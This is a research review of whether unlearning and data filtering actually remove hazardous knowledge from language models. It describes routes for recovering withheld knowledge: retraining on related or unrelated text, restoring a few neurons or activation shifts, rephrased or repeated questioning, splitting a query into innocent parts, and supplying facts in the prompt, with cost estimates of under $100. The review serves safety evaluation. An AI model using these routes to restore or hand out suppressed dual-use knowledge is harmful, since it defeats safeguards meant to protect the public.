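Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. The model had learned the facts in pretraining. One set contained the years of twentieth-century events, another contained MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little in common, and a third contained WMDP questions that did not overlap with one another. The unlearning used plain sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not pass just by avoiding a familiar format.

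They report a recovery rate:

R = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining)

The original model is retrained too, because practice with the format can raise a score without adding knowledge. Among runs in which unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%, R was at least 88% for every method. Guessing inflates R slightly. If the original model scores 80%, an R of 88% means that the unlearned model scores 70.4%. Measured from the 25% expected by chance, the unlearned model still recovers (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 83%, of the original model's margin.

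The methods may have removed too little because they also had to preserve the ordinary knowledge in the retain set. Deeb and Roger therefore applied RMU much more strongly to the historical dates, until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25% and the model was useless for ordinary purposes. Retraining still restored most of the dates, so RMU had not removed that knowledge.

They also built a model that they knew still held the facts. They taught it the random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that held the facts stayed the same. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, so the test does detect hidden knowledge, even when the model has learned to hide only particular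 people's birthdays.

In the ordinary birthday experiment, without frozen layers, RMU again hid the facts, but R was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that only guesses has an R of at least 25%, so these methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a brief round of fine-tuning are less deeply stored than facts from pretraining and are easier to erase. Many unlearning experiments teach a model invented facts and then remove them, so they may overstate how thoroughly a method would remove real hazardous knowledge.

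A high recovery rate shows that the knowledge remained, but a low rate does not prove that it was removed, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, where training on the other facts would not uncover it. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it does not work for most skills. For example, relearning half of Python's syntax also teaches much of the other half.

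### Recovery by asking differently

Some hidden knowledge comes out without any retraining. Most benchmarks score one answer per question, but a chatbot generates answers partly at random, so a user who asks again may get a different one. *Leak@k* (2025) measures the chance that supposedly forgotten information appears in at least one of k answers. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 50 answers reveals it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Across three common benchmarks, including WMDP, the study found that information kept resurfacing under ordinary sampling, regardless of the unlearning method.

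Changing the question can have a larger effect. Microsoft Research's post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 30, 2026) pointed out that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting while the knowledge remains recoverable. In the paper behind the post, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget two of the authors. One, AltPO, penalises the true answers and rewards plausible false ones.

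Forget quality measures how closely a model's behavior on the forgotten material resembles that of a model that never saw it, with 1 as the best score. For the leakage column, the researchers asked the same 40 questions with altered wording and framing, and another model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed. Replies scoring above 0.2 out of 1 counted as leaks.

| Method | Forget quality | Replies that leaked (%) |
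|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

SimNPO had an almost perfect forgetting score, yet it lowered leakage by less than 13 points. Leakage rates ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on the method and the form of the question. The questions that leaked most were largely different for each method, so a developer can't learn much about one method by testing another.

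The leakage figures are probably too high as a measure of remembered facts. The threshold of 0.2 is low, and an automated questioner kept revising its attempts when they failed, which few ordinary users would do. A person who checked ten replies without seeing the automatic scores agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. Gupta and colleagues also compare the unlearned models with the unprotected one, not with a model that had never been trained on the two authors, so it is unclear how many "leaks" come from lucky guesses and lenient judging. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the main finding that a forget quality near 1 is a poor guide to how a model responds to a persistent questioner.

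Plain translation had much less effect. Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages and found leaks in 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%). But they used a different measure here, the overlap in wording between the reply and the reference answer, so the result does not show that unlearning carries over well between languages. If a model replied in Japanese and the reference was in English, the overlap would be close to zero whatever the reply revealed. They recorded no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, and the highest rate, 10%, in German.

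### Looking for the knowledge inside

Another way to tell whether knowledge was hidden or removed is to look at how a model arrives at its wrong answers. As part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that various developers had made to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, concludes that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

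According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 could no longer pick the right letter but still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

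The knowledge was hidden in two main ways. In some models, text about computer security set off a disturbance that scrambled the later computation, much as Dang and colleagues found with RMU. The methods that looked best on the ordinary multiple-choice test worked this way. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and the model suppressed it shortly before the output. In a few of the models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons, the individual computing units within the layers, to their earlier state was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

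In models unlearned with two other methods, the right answer ranked first on 32 to 47% of questions. Cancelling a single shift in the activations raised that share to between 72 and 84%. As with Arditi and Chughtai's experiment on RMU, a change this small could hardly have taught the models the facts. This evidence supports Deeb and Roger's conclusion without relying on retraining, and it covers many more unlearned models than they tested.

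### How long a filtered model holds out

A filtered model should do better on all of these tests, because it has no hidden knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested this on language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained several from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with all the data and some with data filtered for hazardous biology. The stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two listed terms, which came to 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the text for a shorter final stage. The milder filter rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and deleted about half of them.

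The researchers first had to fix their test, because some questions could be answered without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together. For these, they compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer separately.

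On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains an existing model so that its activations on hazardous text turn away from their original direction. The researchers observed no loss of general ability in subjects outside biology, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore gave roughly equal protection before anyone tampered with the weights.

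EleutherAI trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the withheld subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted relearning the material throughout, whereas other researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. EleutherAI estimates that this is more than a tenfold improvement.

In a second experiment, closer to Deeb and Roger's logic, EleutherAI retrained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous material. The models with circuit breaking soon answered the hazardous questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles contained no hazardous biology, so the models with circuit breaking must have had that knowledge in their weights all along. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard without meaning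 to.

Filtering did less well when the researchers disturbed the models' internal activity directly instead of retraining them. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their scores on the harder version did not. EleutherAI suspects that the disturbance taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted this kind of tampering better than either did alone.

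The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information, but this failed. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the rewritten versions into the training data. Models trained on this data seemed slightly slower to relearn the true facts, but they often scored higher on the hazardous questions than models trained with filtering alone. The false documents may have made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

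Filtering also seems to protect durably against only some kinds of harm. EleutherAI tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. This explanation fits the results so far, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of harm in otherwise identical models.

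These models were only modestly capable. EleutherAI stopped improving them once the unfiltered one answered half of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and did not train them as chatbots. This kind of test also gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since a better retraining method might restore the knowledge sooner.

### A filtered protein model, and the price of undoing it

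The institute returned to the question in October 2026, this time with protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting masked ones. Biologists use them to estimate what a mutation does, and most developers release the weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, then measured how hard it was to undo the filtering.

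The effect on prediction is measured in nats, the unit of the loss when its logarithm is natural. If the loss rises by x nats, the probability the model gives to the right amino acid is multiplied by e^(−x) on average. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, which changes the probability by less than 1%. On viral proteins, the broadest filter raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.161 nats, so the probability fell by about 15%.

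The narrowest filter removed only entries for viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the total, while the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the total. The broadest filter deleted 42 times as much as the narrowest, but its effect on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. Much of the lost ability was in predicting a single family of viruses, the one the unfiltered models had predicted best, so an average over all viral proteins can make the protection look more even than it is.

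On a more practical task, ranking mutations by their measured effects, filtering made a significant difference only in the two largest models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered the average rank correlation with laboratory results by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

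Filtering was selective and its effect increased with scale, but it was also cheap to reverse. Retraining the 3-billion-parameter model on the missing proteins restored its predictions of viral sequences after 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). Maiwald and colleagues convert this into 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Recovering the ability to rank mutations took about a third as much computation. At every model size, 1.4 billion tokens of retraining were enough, less than 0.5% of the 315 billion used in pretraining.

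Retraining made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, their loss on these proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than filtering had changed it. But after the researchers fine-tuned the recovered 3-billion-parameter model to rank mutations, its correlation was within 0.005 of the unfiltered model's on both viral and other proteins.

Another result shows why Deeb and Roger insist on independent facts. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had always allowed. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning. The model had never seen viral proteins, so fine-tuning can't have recovered hidden knowledge of them. It had learned something about proteins in general that also applied to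 viral ones. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model, and hadn't checked whether learning one set of facts helps with the other, would wrongly conclude that the unlearning had failed.

### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

In absolute terms, recovering the withheld knowledge took more compute in larger protein models. It took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs at 35 million parameters, 0.29 to 0.44 at 150 million, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Larger models learn more from each token, so Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer tokens. But filtering also leaves larger models further behind, which more than cancels that advantage.

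That seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, who found that larger language models needed less retraining in proportion to their pretraining. Part of the disagreement may come from how much pretraining the models got. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens, so the proportion rises whenever the number of retraining tokens does. When larger models also get more pretraining, the proportion can fall even as the amount of retraining rises. The two studies also used different kinds of model and filtered different subjects, and each protein model comes from a single training run.

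The absolute cost matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But their data stop at 3 billion parameters, where the cost is still under $80, and extending the trend to models hundreds of times larger would be guesswork.

### What "under $100" assumes

Maiwald and colleagues also conclude that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They estimate that one of EleutherAI's retraining runs took close to 10 hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. EleutherAI reported about 17 hours on two H200s but didn't make clear whether that covered one run or all four. The 10-hour estimate is plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million is about 12.6 exaFLOPs, slightly less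 than it took to recover the 3-billion-parameter protein model.

However, the two papers describe the same run differently. Maiwald and colleagues say that recovering the lost performance takes at most 10,000 steps. EleutherAI says that this was the longest retraining it tried, and that the filtered models resisted it. By EleutherAI's account, $50 pays for an attempt that largely failed, and the price of a complete recovery is unknown. It may still be low, since ten times as much computation would cost about $500. EleutherAI also says that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more.

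Both groups agree that the estimate leaves out the work of collecting the data. EleutherAI retrained its models on a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents from the makers of WMDP. Based on what WMDP cost to produce, it expects that someone without such a collection might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and would need expert help. It expects truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how good the collection has to be.

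The protein result is a poor guide to how hard it is to restore withheld knowledge to a language model, even though the computing costs are similar. Viral protein sequences are mostly public and already in the form the model needs. For other knowledge, filtering protects better when the missing text is harder to find, so it gives little protection for textbook material such as the answers to the chemistry teacher's questions.

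### Attempts at lasting unlearning

Filtering requires a new pretraining run, so researchers keep looking for unlearning that lasts. Even methods designed to resist retraining have a poor record. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After both models were retrained in the same way, the RepNoise model was as accurate on the held-out facts as the original model.

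Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning should target only the representations specific to the unwanted facts. A sentence about a hazardous fact activates many of the same representations as any other sentence, and an update that targets all of them damages general ability. Their method looks for the common part with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. If a is a model's activation and P projects it onto those directions, the method computes the update from a − Pa, which is mostly specific to the fact. It treats the gradients in the same way. Sondej and Yang report that this removes WMDP facts robustly without disrupting general performance.

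Distillation into fresh weights (Lee, Foote and colleagues) and token removal (Rathi and Radford) have a more solid rationale, because neither has to clear knowledge out of weights that already hold it. Both made relearning slower, but both require a developer to pay for much or all of another training run.

### When the knowledge is there by design

Conditional suppression is designed to let the provider bring the knowledge back. Token Inoculation assumes closed weights, and the provider restores the answers for approved users by adding the mark. A relearning test on such a model would measure how well the suppression withstands someone who has the weights, a situation the method was not designed for. It would not show that removal had failed, because the method only suppresses the knowledge.

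The figures for circuit breaking suggest that training on unrelated text can undo a safeguard that tries to scramble the knowledge. Refusals leave the knowledge intact, so they are unlikely to last longer once the weights are released. A provider that keeps the weights closed but sells fine-tuning runs a similar risk unless it tests each customer's model afterwards.

Filtering therefore has a clear advantage when anyone can download the model's weights, provided the missing text is hard to obtain. The advantage is smaller when the model runs only on a provider's servers, because outsiders cannot retrain it either way. The table shows what each method withstood and what the person trying to recover the knowledge needed.

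| Method | Access assumed | Cost or extent of recovery | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by separate software | Weights | Nothing, because a downloaded model runs without it | Follows from how steering works |
| Circuit breaking, 6.9 billion parameters | Weights | A short round of training on unrelated text | EleutherAI |
| RMU and two other unlearning methods, 8 billion | Weights and 628 of the unlearned questions | At least 88% of the original accuracy on other questions | Deeb and Roger |
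| Unlearning of invented facts, 3 billion | Questions only | Leaks in 73 to 84% of replies, compared with 87.5% without unlearning | Gupta and colleagues |
| Filtering of viral proteins, 3 billion | Weights and public sequences | 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79 | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtering of hazardous biology, 6.9 billion | Weights and specialist text | Resisted 305 million tokens of retraining, worth about $50 in computing; full cost unknown | EleutherAI; price from Maiwald and colleagues |
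| Token Inoculation, 14 billion | Questions only, with the mark under the provider's control | Typing the mark did not help users; the provider can restore access at no cost | Lee, Han and Yun |

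## Can a model work out, or be handed, what it was made to forget?

Even if a method removes every trace of a fact from the weights, the model may still state the fact in its answers. It may infer the fact from others it retains, or read it in a document that a user or a search tool supplies. Neither requires retraining or a copy of the weights.

### When the missing fact follows from others

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the Harry Potter books, are siblings. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, point out that the model may still know who their parents are, and could infer from this that they are siblings. More generally, if A and B together imply C, and the model keeps A, B and its ability to reason, it can infer C again after C is deleted. The developer could also delete A or B, but that would remove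 knowledge nobody objected to. Weakening the model's reasoning would spoil it for ordinary use. Training it to avoid this one conclusion would only suppress the conclusion, since the model would still have everything it needs to reach it.

The argument applies only when C follows from something else the model knows. The WHO's founding date of 1948 doesn't follow from any general principle, and the random birth years Deeb and Roger used were almost impossible to guess from one another. But a model can still work out an arbitrary fact from a closely related one. If it knows the WHO turned 75 in 2023, it can subtract to get 1948, so a forget set has to include the anniversary as well as the date.

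For dual-use knowledge, the argument is therefore strongest where general principles largely determine the answer. The chemistry teacher's question about overheating is an example, because the answer follows from how substances produce and lose heat. The argument is much weaker for a rare detail that chemists could learn only by experiment.

### The cost of closing every route

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the argument. Let K be the facts a model knows and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything one can deduce from K by applying the rules repeatedly. A method that removes the facts U has "deeply" unlearned a fact k only if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R), which means that k can't be deduced from the remaining facts, K \ U.

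To test this, the researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They trained four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts, then used four unlearning methods to remove each of 55 relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the relationship itself with little other damage. Blocking every way to derive it from other relationships was much harder, and could require the model to lose more than ten facts.

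Wu and colleagues measured recall and accuracy. Removing any one of several minimal sets of facts may be enough to block the derivation. Recall is the share of such a set that the method removed, calculated for the set it came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that survived. No method averaged 0.8 on both. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, so making the model forget one family relationship also removed almost a quarter of the other facts. Even at a recall of 0.8, the model may still be able to derive the target fact, because blocking the derivation requires removing every fact in the set. The damage was worst among facts closely related to the target. On the two largest models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

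Wang and colleagues tried to limit this loss by removing as few supporting facts as possible. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target, then removes the fact in each chain that the model is least confident in. Suppose a model connects Ron to Ginny through their father, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in the two links, and through their mother, with 0.95 and 0.7. The method would break both chains by removing the 0.8 and 0.7 links, whose confidences add up to 1.5, compared with 3.35 for all four links.

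They tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. The table shows their results with NPO. "Routes broken" is 1 if the model gets at least one fact wrong on every chain, with partial credit for lost confidence. "Nearby answers unchanged" covers related facts that the developer wanted to keep. The last column shows accuracy on a general reasoning test.

| Model | What was unlearned | Routes broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
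|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target facts only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target facts only | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

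Removing all the supporting facts severely damaged Gemma. Removing the smallest possible set of them avoided this but left many ways to work out the target facts. In Qwen, unlearning the targets alone blocked most of these, presumably because the damage spread to neighbouring facts.

These scores come from multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts, so a fact that is suppressed but still stored in the model counts as gone. The 100 targets were also the ones with the most supporting chains, which makes them unusually easy to derive. But the method became less effective with more targets. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Chemistry also lacks the short list of rules that family ties follow, so a developer could hardly be sure of having found every route to a hazardous conclusion.

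### How well models connect what they know

A model can combine facts in writing, by reasoning step by step before it answers. It can also combine them without writing out the steps while it produces an answer. If it combines them during training, the conclusion is already in the weights when someone asks.

Models combine learned facts much more easily when they can reason in writing. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to four models, including GPT-4o, such as whom Russ married and where that person was born. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models usually answered correctly when they could reason in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though they knew both facts.

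One possible explanation is that a model's layers run in a fixed order. To chain two facts silently, the model has to find the first in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues trained a model to store the facts in that order, but it still failed to chain them. The models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

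That last result matters most here, because the facts that remain after unlearning mostly come from pretraining. Newer models combine such facts far better than older ones. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures may be slightly too high, because Greenblatt could not reliably turn off the model's hidden reasoning. But most users have no reason to turn it off, so these results understate what a model can work out in normal use.

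Out-of-context reasoning is the use of facts from training that are absent from the prompt. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model could use it to recover a fact that a developer had censored from the training data, if hints remained in many separate documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". No single statement was enough to locate a place, but each distance put it on a circle around a known city, and several circles together fixed its position. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown place.

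When asked directly, without written reasoning, the models correctly named cities known to them by code numbers, such as City 50337 (Paris), 56% of the time on average across five cities. They could also often pick out a typical local food. In another experiment, models learned from the results of individual flips whether a coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

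The ability was unreliable, however, and failed on more complicated patterns. Treutlein and colleagues had also filled their training data with relevant clues, whereas the hints in ordinary pretraining text are scattered among millions of unrelated documents. They concluded in 2024 that models were unlikely to be able to do this yet in cases that mattered for safety. Later work has found more examples, some surprising. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. But this was a change in the model's manner, and a model that can infer a period from its vocabulary may still be unable to reconstruct a technical procedure from passing mentions.

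Data filtering does well on relearning tests, but a model may still be able to work out a filtered fact. A filter removes the documents that state the fact and may keep those that imply it. Maiwald and colleagues saw a mild version of this when their filtered protein model got better at predicting viral proteins after training only on non-viral ones.

### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

Language models can also learn and use a definition or a set of instructions from the prompt, without any change to their weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that because of this in-context learning, forgetting alone cannot control what a model does.

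In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. A user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" too, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

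The user looks for a prompt that makes the unlearned model answer questions about the removed subject roughly as the original model would. Better unlearning doesn't prevent this, because the same method applies equally to a model that never saw the material. For instance, EleutherAI's models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, and that these filters will also have limits because the meaning of a request depends on its context.

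*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, and its tiger example favours its argument because a single sentence restores everything that was missing. The more knowledge a developer has removed, the more the user has to supply. Someone who can explain a specialised subject completely and correctly already has most of what the developer wanted to withhold, and the model only helps to explain or apply it. Removal fails the standard that Shumailov and colleagues set, that the model should be unable to perform the task at all. It can still meet a lower standard, that users should not be able to get the missing knowledge from the model.

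A search tool weakens this defence because the model can look for the right document, so the user no longer has to find it or know that it exists. If the material is public, removing it from the weights then adds little protection beyond the search tool's own restrictions. Removal is more useful when the material is hard to find online.

### When users want the model to read what it forgot

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, start from the same fact but treat it as something to preserve. In their example, a developer has removed outdated tax rules from a model so that it won't give obsolete advice, but a user who pastes in an old rule to compare it with the current one still expects the model to understand it. The abstract of the paper's 2026 ICML version gives copyrighted book chapters and people's incomes as other examples of material to remove.

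Peng and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, forget 1%, 5% or 10% of what they had learned about invented authors. They then asked the models about the forgotten authors, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Another language model marked each reply right or wrong.

All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied answer. With 5% of the material forgotten, scores on Gemma fell by 15.5% to 100%. After RMU, the model answered none of the questions correctly even when given the answer, and in one case wrote strings of meaningless syllables.

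This failure is further evidence that RMU suppresses a subject rather than removing facts about it. A model never trained on text about these authors should still be able to repeat a sentence about them.

To fix this, Peng and colleagues added a third term, weighted by μ, to the usual unlearning objective, so that L = L_F + λ · L_R + μ · C. C is the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original model's, averaged over the forgotten questions when each is given with its answer. Distillation lowers the same kind of measure, which is zero when the two models' predictions match. The table shows the share of correct replies before and after adding the term, with 5% of the material forgotten. UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted word probabilities instead of penalising the true answer.

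| Model and method | Correct without help (lower is better) | Correct with the answer supplied (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

General performance changed by no more than 0.03. With NPO, both models recalled slightly more of the forgotten material after the repair. The main test was easy, because the model only had to repeat or rephrase what it had just read. The repaired model also handled a reworded passage and one that required a simple inference, but Peng and colleagues tried these with only one question. The new term also trains the model to imitate the original model on the facts it should forget, which might help keep those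 facts in the weights. Only a relearning test could rule that out.

The repair is a clear improvement for tax rules and incomes, but for dual-use chemistry it restores the ability that worries Shumailov and colleagues. A teacher could paste in a textbook page and get help with it, and so could a person with bad intent. A developer mainly concerned about misuse may prefer the unrepaired model, even though it won't help the teacher either.

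### Harmless pieces

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which may consist of particular facts, from capabilities, which come from many pieces of knowledge working together. They argue that the effect of particular training examples is easiest to remove, and that general knowledge taught by many examples is harder. Knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts and abilities that no particular example taught are the hardest to remove. A model could, for instance, rebuild a removed cybersecurity skill from basic programming concepts. Barez and colleagues therefore want unlearning tests to check what a model can do by combining the knowledge it still has. They do not measure how often models rebuild hazardous abilities this way.

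Removing a fact leaves in place the facts that imply it, because they have legitimate uses. Conditional suppression has a different problem. Suppose a system must not reveal that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A user asks who Ron's father is, then asks for the names of Arthur's children. Neither question mentions siblings, so a system that judges each request separately has no reason to refuse either. The user can then work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings without the model's help, and could have done so even if the sibling fact had been deleted from the weights.

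If the model draws the conclusion itself, suppression has an advantage, because the conclusion appears in the model's reasoning or reply, where the system may recognise and block it. A model that has lost the fact might work it out again without identifying it as something to withhold. Barez and colleagues raise the related concern that a model without detailed knowledge of software vulnerabilities may fail to detect them in new settings. Its safeguards may therefore depend on some of the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. Lee, Han and Yun similarly hold that a model needs knowledge of a hazard to refuse it precisely, though the evidence for this is still thin. The problem is less serious if a separate filter does the checking, as Shumailov and colleagues allow, because the filter need not have the same gaps in its knowledge.

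## What does each choice cost in legitimate ability?

A hazardous fact is harder to work out if the facts that imply it are also removed, but then honest users lose those facts too. Other ways of withholding dual-use knowledge cause similar losses. General tests such as MMLU often don't detect these losses, because the damage is usually worst in the subjects closest to the hazard, which are the ones a chemistry teacher needs.

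### Why the damage spreads

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons why unlearning hazardous knowledge also damages harmless knowledge. First, harmless and hazardous texts on a subject use the same technical vocabulary. Second, the early and middle layers, where the model identifies what words and phrases refer to, process both kinds of text similarly, and the difference in purpose emerges mainly in later layers. Third, a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts share weights, and changing those weights to degrade one answer changes other answers too.

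Lee, Han and Yun plotted the activations of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B on hazardous biology questions from WMDP and benign virology questions from MMLU, using the two directions in which the activations varied most. The region that contained 90% of the hazardous questions also contained 43% of the benign ones.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how much unlearning one set of passages harms a model's predictions on other text. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, built 100 forget sets of 50 passages, and unlearned each set separately, comparing the models' perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) before and after. Gradient ascent without a retain term multiplied Llama 3.1-8B's perplexity by 5.20 on the forget set, by 3.80 on other passages about the same topic, and by 2.42 on the other nine topics. NPO and UNDIAL did much less damage, but they also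 raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5 to 65%.

Su and colleagues compare runs that forget by different amounts using the ratio ρ = log(a)/log(b), where a is the factor by which perplexity rose on some other text and b is the factor by which it rose on the forget set. A ρ of 0 means perplexity on the other text did not change, and a ρ of 1 means it rose by the same factor as on the forget set. The averages above give log 3.80 / log 5.20 = 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for the other topics.

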